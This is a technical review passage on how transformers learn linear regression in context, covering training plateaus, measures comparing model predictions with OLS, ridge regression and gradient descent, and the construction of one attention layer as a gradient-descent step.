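For a single layer of linear attention, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, can explain the plateau mathematically. The layer's prediction contains products of two trained weights, one from the value matrix and one from the combined key and query matrices. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other, so when both start near zero, both barely move. They grow exponentially, but from such a small start that the growth is invisible at first. The time to escape is approximately

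T ≈ (τ/‖Λ²‖) ln(1/w_init)

where Λ is the covariance of the inputs, ‖Λ²‖ is the root of the summed squares of the entries of Λ², w_init is the initial size of the weights, and τ is a time constant. Starting with weights a thousand times smaller therefore adds a fixed amount to the plateau instead of making it a thousand times longer.

For standard Gaussian inputs, ‖Λ²‖ is √d, so the formula predicts shorter plateaus in higher dimensions, the opposite of what Garg and colleagues observed. But the outputs become larger as d grows. If one shrinks the task weights to keep the output variance constant, the predicted plateau grows as √d. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) likewise derives a plateau that grows as √q, where q is the number of dimensions that the task vectors span. The constant-variance version is probably the fairer comparison,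 since Adam largely cancels the overall scale of the gradients, although neither theory covers Adam.

The number of drops in the loss depends on the architecture. If the key and query matrices are separate, as in real transformers, the loss of the linear attention layer can fall in several steps. At each step the model begins to use another principal component of the inputs, starting with the direction in which they vary most. Zhang, Singh and colleagues also saw multiple drops with softmax attention.

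Training on several function classes together can greatly shorten the plateau. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, with ten-dimensional inputs and 120 pairs per prompt, a model trained only on linear functions took 35,600 steps to leave it. When the training also included five other classes, among them quadratic functions, the model took only 1,900 steps, even though linear functions then made up just a sixth of the prompts. (Garg and colleagues saw almost no plateau in ten dimensions, but their prompts were much shorter, so plateau lengths from different setups are hard to compare.)

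Kim and colleagues suggest that the classes share some structure that is hard to learn, and that training on several classes makes it easier to find. A model saved just as it left the plateau on one class had a shorter plateau when it was then trained on another, which supports this idea. They also tested whether the shared structure was an induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and repeats what followed it. Training a model first on a retrieval task that requires this circuit did not noticeably shorten the later plateaus, so the shared structure must include something else, which is still unknown.

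Kwon and colleagues prove a version of this effect for linear attention, where two sets of linear tasks share some directions of w. The shared directions appear in more of the prompts, so the model learns them first and then quickly learns the rest. They predict that this shortens the main part of the plateau by at most about 17%. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, adding just one other class shortened the plateau for linear functions by 61% on average, so this theory seems to explain only a small part of the effect.

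Plateaus also make failed training runs hard to interpret. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, two kinds of sparse parity function, which multiply two or three hidden ±1 inputs, looked unlearnable after a million steps of training on them alone. When trained on the mixture of six classes, the same architecture left the plateau on both within 3,200 steps.

### Model size and dimension

Garg and colleagues repeated the experiment in 10 to 50 dimensions with networks of three sizes. The smallest had three layers and 0.2 million weights, and the middle one had six layers and 1.2 million weights. They measured the error after twice as many examples as dimensions, when OLS has no error. The networks' error rose with the dimension and fell with network size. Larger networks were usually also more accurate on prompts unlike those they were trained on.

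Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that network size hardly mattered when the number of training tasks was limited. The two results are compatible. With few tasks, the main difficulty is generalising to new ones, and a larger network does not help much with that. When every prompt contains a new task, the remaining difficulty is carrying out the computation accurately, which more layers and weights make easier.

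### Sparse functions, trees and networks

The same method works for classes where the best algorithm is less obvious. Garg and colleagues trained a separate model for each class, again with 20-dimensional inputs, and scaled the errors so that predicting zero gives an error of 1.

| Function class | Examples | Transformer's error | Error of other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with 3 nonzero weights | 5 | 0.58 | Lasso 0.62 |
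| Linear, with 3 nonzero weights | 10 | 0.09 | Lasso 0.08 |
| Decision trees of depth 4 | 100 | 0.12 | Greedy tree learning 0.80, XGBoost 0.62 |
| Two-layer networks with 100 hidden units | 100 | 0.17 | Network trained on the examples 0.17 |

Lasso is least squares with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero. OLS cannot exploit sparsity, and its expected error is 0.75 with five examples and 0.5 with ten. The transformer therefore learned in pretraining that most weights are zero, so it needed fewer examples.

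The comparison is uneven for decision trees, where the transformer's result looks most impressive. Each tree in this class checks only whether certain coordinates are positive. The transformer could learn this from millions of training prompts, while greedy tree learning and XGBoost, a standard method that combines many trees, had only the 100 examples. When Garg and colleagues gave these two methods only the signs of the inputs, their errors fell to 0.50 and 0.31, respectively. The transformer's error was still much lower, but nobody knows the lowest possible error for this class, so how close the transformer is to optimal is also unknown.

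The transformer trained on two-layer networks also learned linear functions, with errors of 0.34, 0.05 and 0.01 after 20, 50 and 100 examples. A two-layer network trained by gradient descent on the same examples had errors of 0.37, 0.04 and 0.003. The transformer's result is weaker evidence of generalisation to a new class than it appears, because linear functions belong to the training class. The hidden units compute max(0, z), and z = max(0, z) − max(0, −z), so two units can represent any linear function exactly, though random sampling would practically never produce such a network. OLS needs only 20 examples to learn a linear function here, so the transformer's slower progress suggests that it was fitting the data as if a network had generated them.

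### What later studies kept and changed

Many later studies keep the Gaussian inputs and weights, the new task for each prompt and the squared error, but change other parts of the setup. *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2023) keeps the alternating tokens and the prediction at every input, but puts the outputs in a separate coordinate. It also adds noise to the labels, which makes ridge regression the optimal method, and passes the inputs through a fixed neural network before applying the linear function. The transformer has to learn this network in pretraining and the linear function from each prompt. Its error was close to the optimum.

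Theoretical work tends to simplify the model much further. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, Bai and Huang (2026) use one layer of linear attention with a fixed value matrix, which leaves only 420 weights that affect the prediction for 20-dimensional inputs. The prediction is linear in the trained weights, so pretraining is a linear regression, and they can solve its entire course exactly, even for a finite set of training prompts. But in the analysis of Zhang, Singh and colleagues, the plateau comes from multiplying two trained weights, so fixing one of them removes that cause.

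Bai and Huang also train only on the error at the query. So do Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, which studies polynomials and splines (curves made of polynomial pieces). Li and colleagues' models failed when the loss left out most positions, so results for a model trained only on the query may not carry over to one trained on every prefix.

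### What the design leaves open

Because the labels have no noise, OLS, ridge regression with a vanishing penalty and gradient descent run to convergence all recover w exactly once there are at least 20 examples. Low error there is therefore equally good evidence for each of them. Garg and colleagues point out that a model trained without noise cannot be expected to discover the regularisation that noisy data require. Guo and colleagues' results indicate that transformers can learn it if the training prompts contain noise.

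The single input distribution is a more serious limitation. For 40 standard Gaussian inputs in 20 dimensions, the eigenvalues of XᵀX/n lie mostly between about 0.09 and 2.9. An approximate method of inverting this matrix that worked only within that range would be accurate on almost every training prompt, but could fail badly if the inputs were stretched in one direction. Garg and colleagues' main result therefore shows only that the model's error is close to that of OLS on prompts drawn from the training distribution. Their tests on altered prompts gave mixed results.

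## Comparing the model's predictions with known regression methods

To find out which regression method a model resembles, one has to compare its predictions with those of each method on the same prompts. The low error of the transformer that Garg and colleagues trained does not identify the method. After 40 examples, even ridge regression with λ = 0.1 has an expected error of only about 0.00006, a tenth of the transformer's, so a model that ran ridge regression slightly inaccurately could have had the same error as the transformer.

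### Two measures of agreement

Akyürek and colleagues use two measures for this. Let A(S)(x) be the prediction of method A for the query x, given the examples S. The squared prediction difference (SPD) between two methods is

SPD(A, B) = E[(A(S)(x_q) − B(S)(x_q))²]

where the average runs over prompts. The true output does not appear in this formula, so two methods that always make the same mistakes have an SPD of zero.

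The model's error already gives its SPD from one method, the Bayes predictor, which outputs the average of y given everything in the prompt. *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* (2023) shows that this SPD equals the model's Bayes gap, the amount by which its error exceeds the lowest possible error. A model that reaches the lowest possible error must therefore make the Bayes predictor's predictions. Above that minimum, models with equal errors can make different predictions. Suppose the lowest possible error is 0.5 and two models both have an error of 0.6. Each has an SPD of 0.1 from the Bayes predictor, but their SPD from each other can range from 0, if they deviate from it identically, to 0.4, if their deviations are exactly opposite.

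The second measure, the implicit linear weight difference (ILWD), compares fitted weights. Keep the examples fixed, collect the method's predictions for many extra queries x'_i, and find the weights that reproduce them best:

ŵ_A = the w that minimises Σ_i (A(S)(x'_i) − w·x'_i)²

ILWD(A, B) = E[‖ŵ_A − ŵ_B‖²]

Unlike Garg and colleagues' gradient test, the implicit linear weight difference (ILWD) compares the lengths of the weight vectors as well as their directions. For two linear methods and standard Gaussian queries, however, the ILWD equals the squared prediction difference (SPD), so it adds no evidence beyond the SPD. If the model is not linear, its SPD from a linear method exceeds the ILWD by the mean squared error of the linear fit to the model's predictions. Akyürek and colleagues found that their model was not purely linear when it had fewer examples than dimensions, but became more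 linear with more examples. On short prompts, the ILWD therefore describes only the closest linear approximation to the model.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, instead compare two methods by the cosine similarity of their errors and of their implied weights. Cosine similarity ignores scale, so weights that were all half the right size would count as a perfect match, although Fu and colleagues report the same pattern with ordinary distances. The similarity of errors also depends mostly on the first positions in the prompt, where all sensible methods make large and similar errors, which come mainly from directions of w that the examples have not yet revealed.

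### The match with OLS on noise-free prompts

In their main experiment, Akyürek and colleagues drew eight-dimensional inputs and weights from a standard Gaussian distribution and added no noise. After a search over network sizes, they chose a transformer with 16 layers, a hidden size of 512 and four attention heads. They compared its predictions with those of ordinary least squares, ridge regression, one step of gradient descent on all the examples, one pass of gradient descent that updates after each example, and averages over the three nearest neighbours.

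With both measures divided by the dimension, the squared difference between the transformer's predictions and those of OLS was below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. The outputs have a variance of 1 on this scale, so a squared difference of 0.01 means the predictions differ by about a tenth of a typical output. The other methods matched the transformer's predictions considerably less well, especially nearest neighbours.

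The most informative prompts are those with fewer than eight examples. There the transformer's predictions agreed with those of the minimum-norm solution.

A Gaussian prior centred on zero predicts the choice of the shortest weight vector that fits the examples. The weight vector w has one part in the space spanned by the example inputs and another perpendicular to it. Noise-free examples determine the first part exactly and give no information about the second. If the entries of w are independent and have the same variance, the two parts are also independent, so the perpendicular part still has an average of zero given the examples. The best guess therefore sets the perpendicular part to zero, and any other value would make w longer.

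If the prior over the weights had a nonzero mean, the best estimate would include the part of that mean perpendicular to the example inputs, and the minimum-norm solution would no longer be optimal. The transformer's match with the minimum-norm solution could therefore come from either a fixed bias toward small-norm weights or the weight distribution it learned in pretraining. Changing the pretraining distribution can distinguish these explanations.

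### Noise and the prior

When the outputs contain noise, the Bayes predictor is ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ², where σ² is the variance of the noise and τ² that of each weight. To derive this, start from the log-probability of w given the examples, which up to a constant is

−‖y − Xw‖²/(2σ²) − ‖w‖²/(2τ²)

The first term measures how well w fits the outputs, and the second comes from the prior. The expression is quadratic in w, so the distribution is Gaussian and its average, which gives the best prediction under squared loss, lies at its peak. There the gradient is zero, which means that Xᵀ(y − Xw)/σ² = w/τ². Solving for w gives

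ŵ = (XᵀX + (σ²/τ²)I)⁻¹Xᵀy

*Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) gives the penalty as dσ²/N, which yields the same predictor when the prior variance is 1/d and the squared error is averaged over N examples. *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators* (2024) adds that without the Gaussian assumption, this λ still gives the lowest error among methods whose estimate is linear in the outputs, though a nonlinear method might do better.

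The penalty can change the prediction a lot. For the prompt (1, 0) → 2, (1, 1) → 1 and the query (0, 1), OLS predicts −1. The best prediction is 0 if the noise variance equals the prior variance, and −0.41 if the noise variance is a quarter of the prior variance.

Akyürek and colleagues varied σ² and τ² and found the penalty that brought ridge regression's predictions closest to the transformer's on prompts with fewer examples than dimensions. The best-fitting penalty grew with the noise and equaled the Bayes-optimal σ²/τ² for every combination they tried. This match is stronger evidence than the noise-free one because the theory predicted how the best-fitting penalty would change with σ² and τ².

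Li and colleagues ran a similar test in 20 dimensions with a noise variance of 1. The transformer's error was lower than that of OLS and coincided with that of ridge regression, for which they chose the best of five penalties between 0.01 and the theoretical optimum of 1. They also trained a model on noise-free tasks in which the first weight had variance 1, the second 1/4, the third 1/9, and so on down to 1/400. For weights with covariance Σ, the Bayes-optimal estimate is

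ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²Σ⁻¹)⁻¹Xᵀy

which penalises a weight more if its prior variance is small. Without noise, one takes the limit as σ goes to zero. For the example (1, 1) → 1 with prior variances of 1 and 1/4, the estimate is (0.8, 0.2) instead of the minimum-norm (0.5, 0.5), because the first weight is more likely to be the large one. Again the transformer did better than OLS and matched the optimal curve.

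This result is evidence against the model always using the minimum-norm solution, which would have done no better than OLS. Li and colleagues compare the model's error curve with the Bayes-optimal curve, but they don't compare individual predictions. Still, the closer the two curves are, the closer the model's predictions must be to the Bayes predictor's.

*In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) finds that large transformers mimic the Bayesian predictor beyond linear regression too, on a range of function families for which researchers can compute it. It also finds that some transformers generalise to function classes absent from pretraining, and that their predictions on those classes deviate from the Bayesian predictor's.

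### How the closest method changes with depth

The match with OLS requires a fairly deep network. Akyürek and colleagues also trained shallower models on noise-free prompts, picking the best hidden size and number of heads for each depth, and averaged the SPD over prompts with fewer examples than dimensions. One-layer models came closest to a single step of gradient descent, though even that match was poor. Models with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to OLS.

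These prompts had no noise, so OLS was the best possible method at every depth, and noise can't explain why the shallower models resembled ridge regression. They probably did so because they lacked computing capacity. Hidden size had a similar effect. Models needed a hidden size of at least 16 in eight dimensions and 32 in 16 dimensions to behave much like ridge regression. The same paper's hand-built construction needs a far larger hidden size, which grows with the square of the dimension.

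In another experiment, with 1 to 20 dimensions, Akyürek and colleagues looked for the smallest networks whose predictions were closer to those of OLS than to those of ridge regression with λ = 0.1. One attention head was always enough, but the required depth and hidden size changed in steps with the dimension.

*Transformers as Implicit State Estimators* describes the same progression as also depending on prompt length, with models behaving like ridge regression when the prompt length is at most the dimension and like OLS when it is greater. The depth experiment does not support the claim about prompt length, because it covers only prompts shorter than the dimension, and deep models already matched OLS on those.

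Akyürek and colleagues call the changes with depth "algorithmic phase transitions". However, choosing the closest method from a list produces sharp boundaries even if the models change gradually. If deeper models behaved like ridge regression with ever smaller penalties, they would approach OLS gradually, but the closest method would still switch from ridge to OLS once the penalty was closer to zero than to the smallest ridge penalty on the list.

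### Methods missing from the list

The method that best matches the model's predictions may do so only because it resembles another method that was left out of the comparison. For example, ridge regression and gradient descent can both shrink the ordinary least squares (OLS) weights. In a direction where XᵀX has eigenvalue s, which is the sum of the inputs' squared components along that direction, ridge regression recovers a fraction s/(s + λ) of the OLS weight. Starting from w = 0, k steps of gradient descent, each subtracting ηXᵀ(Xw − y) from w, recover a fraction 1 − (1 − ηs)^k.

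| Eigenvalue s | OLS | Ridge regression, λ = 1 | Five steps of GD, η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 41% |
| 2 | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 100% | 83% | 97% |

Akyürek and colleagues compared their models with one step of gradient descent but not with five steps. A three- or four-layer model that took several gradient steps could therefore have looked like ridge regression.

Fu and colleagues also could not single out one method when they compared a transformer with a different list. The transformer's layers followed the iterations of Newton's method, which repeatedly improves an estimate of the inverse of XᵀX, more closely than those of gradient descent. But BFGS, which builds up a similar estimate from successive gradients, showed the same trend when they added it. They conclude only that the model approximates some method of this family, not Newton's method in particular.

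Averaging over prompts also makes the SPD ambiguous. An SPD of 0.01 could mean that two methods differ by a tenth of a typical output on every prompt, or that they agree exactly on 99% of prompts and differ by a full typical output on the rest.

### Choosing prompts on which the candidates disagree

Researchers who compare neural networks with human vision face a similar difficulty, because accurate networks agree on most ordinary images. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, therefore optimised images until two networks classified them as different digits, and asked 30 people which digits they saw. Any answer is evidence against at least one of the two networks. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) tested six models of human judgement on pairs of faces. Random and systematic samples of pairs could not single out the best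 model, but a set chosen to make the models disagree could, and a second such set gave the same result.

Such prompts are easier to find in regression because the candidates have explicit formulas. For fixed examples, the predictions of two linear methods with weights w_A and w_B differ by (w_A − w_B)·x_q, so among queries of a given length, the predictions differ most when x_q points along w_A − w_B. On the prompt (1, 0) → 2, (1, 1) → 1, the OLS weights are (2, −1) and the ridge weights for λ = 1 are (1, 0). Both methods predict 1 for the query (1, 1). For (1, −1), which points along the difference in weights, OLS predicts 3 and ridge predicts 1. The single gradient step with weights (1.5, 0.5) also predicts 1 for (1, −1), but it predicts 2 for (1, 1), so the two queries together separate all three methods.

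The choice of examples matters as well:

| Methods to separate | Prompts on which they disagree |
|---|---|
| OLS and ridge regression | About as many examples as dimensions, with the query along a direction in which the inputs barely vary |
| Minimum-norm OLS and the estimate weighted by the prior | Fewer examples than dimensions, with part of the query outside the space that the inputs span |
| Ridge regression and several steps of GD | Inputs that vary much more in some directions than in others, with queries along both kinds of direction |
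| Any linear method and nearest neighbour | A query equal to an example input with its sign reversed, for which an exact linear fit reverses the output |

How to find prompts that separate the candidate methods depends on the claim. If the claim concerns only familiar prompts, a tester can draw, for example, 100,000 prompts from the pretraining distribution and keep the thousand on which the candidates' predictions differ most. The tester can do this before running the model, since it requires only the candidates' formulas. If the claim is that the model runs OLS on any input, the tester may also construct prompts that pretraining would almost never have produced. The tester should keep the two sets of results separate, because a failure on constructed prompts does not refute a claim about familiar ones.

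Agreement on prompts chosen in this way helps rank the candidates, but it will usually understate how well they agree with the model on ordinary prompts. Even the best candidate can be a poor match. In Golan and colleagues' study, for example, none of the networks fully explained the human answers. A tester should therefore report the SPD between the model and the best candidate alongside the SPD between the candidates. The test has singled out a method only if the first is much smaller than the second.

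Transformers' predictions can differ from those of ordinary least squares (OLS) on prompts optimised to cause errors. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) altered some of the example inputs to force a chosen wrong answer. The further this answer was from the correct one, the more the transformers' predictions differed from those of OLS, and the difference was larger when the alterations targeted the transformer. Alterations that misled one small transformer usually misled others trained from different random seeds. Alterations transferred poorly between larger transformers, although these models had similar errors on ordinary prompts. Anwar and colleagues say they can't tell whether the larger models run different algorithms or different versions of the same one.

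If two procedures give the same output for every prompt, no prompt can distinguish them. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that the number of trials needed to establish a claim about a mechanism depends on how much evidence each trial provides against the closest mechanism for which the claim is false. If input-output trials provide no such evidence, no number of them is enough. They also trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a binary sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest group of hidden units that reliably carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

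## One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, von Oswald and colleagues work out which weights would make a single layer of linear attention perform one step of gradient descent, then check whether training produces them. They can do this because the layer has so few weights, whereas the inside of a deep transformer is hard to examine.

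### Moving the step from the weights to the targets

Gradient descent changes the task weights w, whereas an attention layer changes tokens and has no obvious place to keep w. The construction gets around this by rewriting the step. On the loss L(w) = (1/2n) Σ_i (w·x_i − y_i)², one step from w_0 changes the weights by

Δw = −(η/n) Σ_i (w_0·x_i − y_i) x_i

and the error on example j becomes

(w_0 + Δw)·x_j − y_j = w_0·x_j − (y_j − Δw·x_j)

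The right-hand side is the error that the old weights would make if the target were y_j − Δw·x_j instead of y_j. One can therefore leave w_0 alone and subtract Δw·x_j from every target. The amount to add to target j is

−Δw·x_j = (η/n) Σ_i (w_0·x_i − y_i)(x_i·x_j)

Each term is a number that depends on example i, multiplied by the dot product of x_i and x_j. A linear attention head computes a sum of the same form, Σ_i (q_j·k_i) v_i, so one can read the required matrices off the formula. With tokens (x_i, y_i), they do the following:

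- The key and query matrices keep the input and discard the output, so that the score q_j·k_i is x_i·x_j.
- The value matrix puts w_0·x_i − y_i in the last entry and zeros everywhere else.
- The projection matrix, which multiplies the head's result before the layer adds it to the token, is η/n times the identity.

The layer then turns (x_j, y_j) into (x_j, y_j − Δw·x_j), as required. The query token starts as (x_q, −w_0·x_q), and the same head changes its last entry to −(w_0 + Δw)·x_q. Negating this entry gives the prediction of the updated weights. If w_0 is zero, the query token starts as (x_q, 0) and the prediction is (η/n) Σ_i y_i (x_i·x_q).

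### The two-example prompt

Take the prompt (1, 0) → 2, (1, 1) → 1 with the query (0, 1), and let w_0 = 0 and η = 1. The query's dot products with the two inputs are 0 and 1, so the prediction is ½(2·0 + 1·1) = 0.5. One step of gradient descent gave the same answer earlier. The layer also updates the examples:

| Token | Input | Last entry before | Change | Last entry after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
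| First example | (1, 0) | 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Second example | (1, 1) | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Query | (0, 1) | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The gradient step gives the weights (1.5, 0.5), which predict 1.5 and 2 for the two examples. The true outputs are 2 and 1, so the remaining errors are 0.5 and −1, which are now the last entries of the example tokens. The weights themselves appear nowhere in the layer. A second layer of the same kind could take another step with these errors as its targets, which is how the construction extends to deeper networks.

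In the table, the first example attends to the second, which is impossible in a model where tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens. For a single layer, this affects only the example tokens, because the query comes last and can attend to all the examples. A more practical limitation is that the layer's weights include the factor 1/n, so weights built for two examples would take a step twice as large as intended on a prompt with four.

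Calling this computation gradient descent is partly a matter of interpretation. When the initial weights are zero, the layer adds up the outputs, each weighted by how similar its input is to the query, without comparing any prediction with an output. Statisticians would call that kernel smoothing. Von Oswald and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are equivalent for one layer. They argue that kernel smoothing no longer adequately describes the computation when several layers correct the targets in turn, since the network is then lowering a loss step by step.

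### A longer construction for a complete transformer

Akyürek and colleagues prove a related result for a transformer with softmax attention, layer normalisation (which rescales each token's vector) and a small network in every layer, and with inputs and outputs in separate tokens. Their Theorem 1 assembles the computation from four operations: copying entries from one token to a later one, multiplying two matrices stored in a token, dividing by a stored number, and applying a fixed linear map plus a constant. Each operation takes one layer. A constant number of layers, with a hidden size proportional to d, can then output w′·x_q, where

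w′ = w − 2α((w·x_i − y_i) x_i + λw)

This step uses a single example, so going through n examples takes about n times as many layers. Updating on one example at a time is also a different algorithm from taking one step on all the examples at once. With 2α = 1 and no penalty, updating on each example in the two-example prompt gives the weights (2, 0) and then (1, −1), while one step on both examples gives (1.5, 0.5).

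The longer construction applies to the architecture people use, but von Oswald and colleagues object that nobody knows whether training produces such weights. Their construction is simple enough to compare directly with trained weights, though it omits softmax and requires each input and its output to share a token.

Requiring each input and output to share a token may not be a serious restriction, because an earlier attention layer can copy each output into the token that holds its input. To test this, von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer attention network on alternating inputs and outputs. It reached the loss of one gradient step, not two, and took about ten times as long to train as a single layer with merged tokens. Just before the loss dropped, the first layer's output at each token began to depend strongly on the next token and on no other. This is consistent with the first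 layer merging the pairs and the second taking the step, though they call the evidence preliminary. Training succeeded only when the first layer used softmax, which is good at copying.

### Whether training finds the constructed weights

In their main test, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single-head linear attention layer on prompts with ten examples in ten dimensions. The inputs were uniform between −1 and 1, the task weights were standard Gaussian, the outputs had no noise, and the loss covered only the query. They compared the trained layer with one that had the constructed weights. In the constructed layer, they fitted only the step size η, choosing the value with the lowest loss on 10,000 tasks.

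The two layers had the same, fairly high loss. With these inputs, the best single step of gradient descent leaves an expected squared error of 1.65, about half the 3.33 from always predicting zero. OLS makes no error here because ten examples determine ten weights, so the trained layer was not running OLS.

They also compared the two layers' predictions and fitted weight vectors on 10,000 new tasks, obtaining the weight vectors from the gradient of the prediction with respect to the query. The predictions agreed almost perfectly over five random seeds, as did the weight vectors, in both direction and length.

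Comparing the trained and constructed weights first requires correcting for scale, because multiplying the value weights by a number and dividing the key-query weights by the same number leaves the layer's output unchanged. After this correction, von Oswald and colleagues averaged the trained and constructed matrices, and the averaged layer had the same loss as the other two. Networks that compute similar outputs in different ways would usually perform badly after such averaging. The similarity is also visible in the matrices themselves. The rescaled key-query matrix is close to the identity on the inputs, and the value matrix passes on only the output.

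They also applied the trained layer repeatedly to its own output, although it had run only once per prompt in training. With full-size updates, both the layer and ordinary gradient descent soon diverged. When they multiplied every update by 0.75, the loss fell steadily for 50 repetitions, by the same amount for both. The layer thus works as an iterative update rule, which is more than kernel smoothing would suggest. It also matched gradient descent when they rescaled the inputs or the task weights, even where gradient descent failed.

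Von Oswald and colleagues extended the comparison to nonlinear functions by placing a small neural network before the attention layer and training the combination to fit sine curves from ten points each. They also trained the same small network with an explicit gradient step on its output layer in place of attention. The two models learned nearly the same starting function and adjusted it to the examples in nearly the same way. Attention can therefore take its gradient step on features that the rest of the network computes, not only on the raw inputs.

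### Why one step is the best this layer can do

The match is less surprising once one considers how little else the layer could have learned. Whatever its weights, one head of linear attention that reads the examples makes a prediction of the form

ŷ = uᵀ G A x_q, with G = Σ_i (x_i, y_i)(x_i, y_i)ᵀ

where pretraining sets only the vector u and the matrix A. The entries of G are sums of products of two numbers from the same example. The Bayes-optimal method for noisy data is ridge regression, which needs the inverse of XᵀX + σ²I, and no fixed u and A can produce that inverse from G for every prompt. The layer can only come as close to ridge regression as its form allows.

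Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, prove what the closest approximation is. If the inputs and task weights are standard Gaussian and the outputs have noise of variance σ², every setting of the weights with the lowest possible pretraining loss makes the prediction

ŷ = η Σ_i y_i (x_i·x_q), where η = E[ŵᵀXᵀy] / E[yᵀXXᵀy]

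and ŵ is the ridge solution with λ = σ². This is one gradient step from zero. Working out the two averages gives η = 1/(n + d + 1 + σ²). With the factor 1/n written separately, as in the construction above, the step size is n/(n + d + 1 + σ²), which is always less than 1. Fewer examples or more noise make the step smaller, because the sum is then a less reliable guide to w. For two noise-free examples in two dimensions the step size is 0.4, so a layer trained on such prompts would predict 0.2 in the worked example instead of 0.5.

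The formula also gives the layer's error. With 40 noise-free examples in 20 dimensions, the best single step leaves 34% of the output variance unexplained. A step size of 1 leaves 53%, and the 12-layer transformer that Garg and colleagues trained leaves 0.06%.

The proof first shows that the pretraining loss equals, up to a constant, the average squared distance between the layer's implied weight vector and the ridge solution ŵ. It then shows that replacing ŵ with ηXᵀy changes the loss only by another constant, so the loss is minimized when the implied weights equal ηXᵀy. This replacement works because of symmetry. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2024), a later version of the paper, explains that every product with an odd number of outputs averages to zero, because the task weights and the noise are as likely to be positive as negative. That removes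 many of the terms that could have distinguished the two targets. The inputs also have no preferred direction, so there is no reason to take a larger step in one direction than in another. The later version adds that the optimal weights are not unique, but they all produce the same predictor.

Mahankali and colleagues also show that the optimum for a single attention layer is still one step of gradient descent for linear regression when the training outputs come from nonlinear functions, such as neural networks with random Gaussian weights. They attribute this to the architecture, which cannot use more complicated structure in the outputs. Finding a gradient step in such a layer is therefore not evidence that the model has identified the kind of function that produced the outputs, since training on many other kinds would have led to the same step, though possibly of a different size.

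### Convergence and the learned matrix

A theorem about the lowest loss does not establish that training reaches it. The loss is not convex, because the trained value weights multiply the trained key-query weights. Zhang and colleagues prove convergence for gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the exact average loss. The proof assumes that the initial weights are small and have a particular block form that keeps the two sets of weights balanced during training. Under these conditions, the gradient's size is bounded below by a function of the excess loss, so training cannot stop at a point worse than the optimum.

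Their inputs may have any covariance matrix Λ that gives every direction some variance. If the pretraining prompts have N examples and the test prompt has n, the trained layer predicts

ŷ = x_qᵀ Γ⁻¹ ((1/n) Σ_i y_i x_i), with Γ = (1 + 1/N) Λ + (tr Λ/N) I

where tr Λ is the sum of the input variances. The part in large brackets is the weight vector after one gradient step with step size 1. The matrix Γ⁻¹ then rescales it, taking larger steps in directions where the pretraining inputs varied little. This is preconditioned gradient descent. If Λ is the identity, Γ⁻¹ only shrinks the step by the factor N/(N + d + 1), in agreement with the result of Mahankali and colleagues for noise-free outputs.

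To see when the prediction is accurate, replace y_i by w·x_i and write S = (1/n) Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ for the covariance of the prompt's own inputs:

ŷ = x_qᵀ Γ⁻¹ S w

For long prompts from the pretraining distribution, S is close to Λ. If N is also large, Γ⁻¹ is close to Λ⁻¹. The two matrices then cancel, leaving x_qᵀw, the correct answer. OLS gets the same answer from x_qᵀ S⁻¹ S w, but it computes the inverse from the prompt, while the trained layer uses an inverse fixed in its weights during pretraining.

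The layer still works when the task changes, because the cancellation doesn't involve w. The weight vector can be far longer than any in pretraining, or point in a direction that was uncommon in pretraining. Noise in the outputs adds a term that averages out over a long prompt. If the outputs are not a linear function of the inputs, the prediction approaches that of the best linear fit. The query can also come from a different distribution than the examples if the prompt is long.

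A change in the covariance of the inputs is different, because it changes S but not Γ⁻¹. If the inputs become c times as large, S grows by a factor of c², and so does the ratio of the prediction to the correct answer. Doubling every input and output in the two-example prompt should double the answer. OLS goes from −1 to −2, but one gradient step with η = 1 goes from 0.5 to 4. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this kind of failure that a transformer whose predictions resemble those of OLS in some settings is not running the same algorithm.

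Training on many different covariances does not solve the problem for this layer. Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient flow still reaches the lowest loss, but the layer has then learned one compromise matrix for all prompts. If the variance of each input coordinate is drawn for every prompt from an exponential distribution with mean 1, the layer's average prediction is only a third of the correct value, even with infinitely long prompts in training and testing. Prompts with large variances cause the largest errors, so training shrinks the step to suit them, which leaves it too small for the rest. Zhang and colleagues' experiments with a GPT-2 architecture show that larger transformers do better on such prompts.

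The length of the pretraining prompts also limits accuracy, however many examples the test prompt contains. With n examples in the test prompt and N in each pretraining prompt, the error on noise-free tasks shrinks as 1/n + 1/N², ignoring the dimension and the covariance, so a longer test prompt reduces only the first term. With N = 40, 20 dimensions and Λ equal to the identity, the prediction approaches 40/61 of the correct value as n grows, which leaves 12% of the variance unexplained, whereas OLS would be exact after 20 examples.

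### Softmax attention with one head and with two

None of these theorems applies directly to softmax attention, which cannot give an example a negative weight. On the two-example prompt, any softmax average of the outputs 2 and 1 is positive, and multiplying it by a fixed positive number keeps it positive, so it cannot equal the correct answer of −1.

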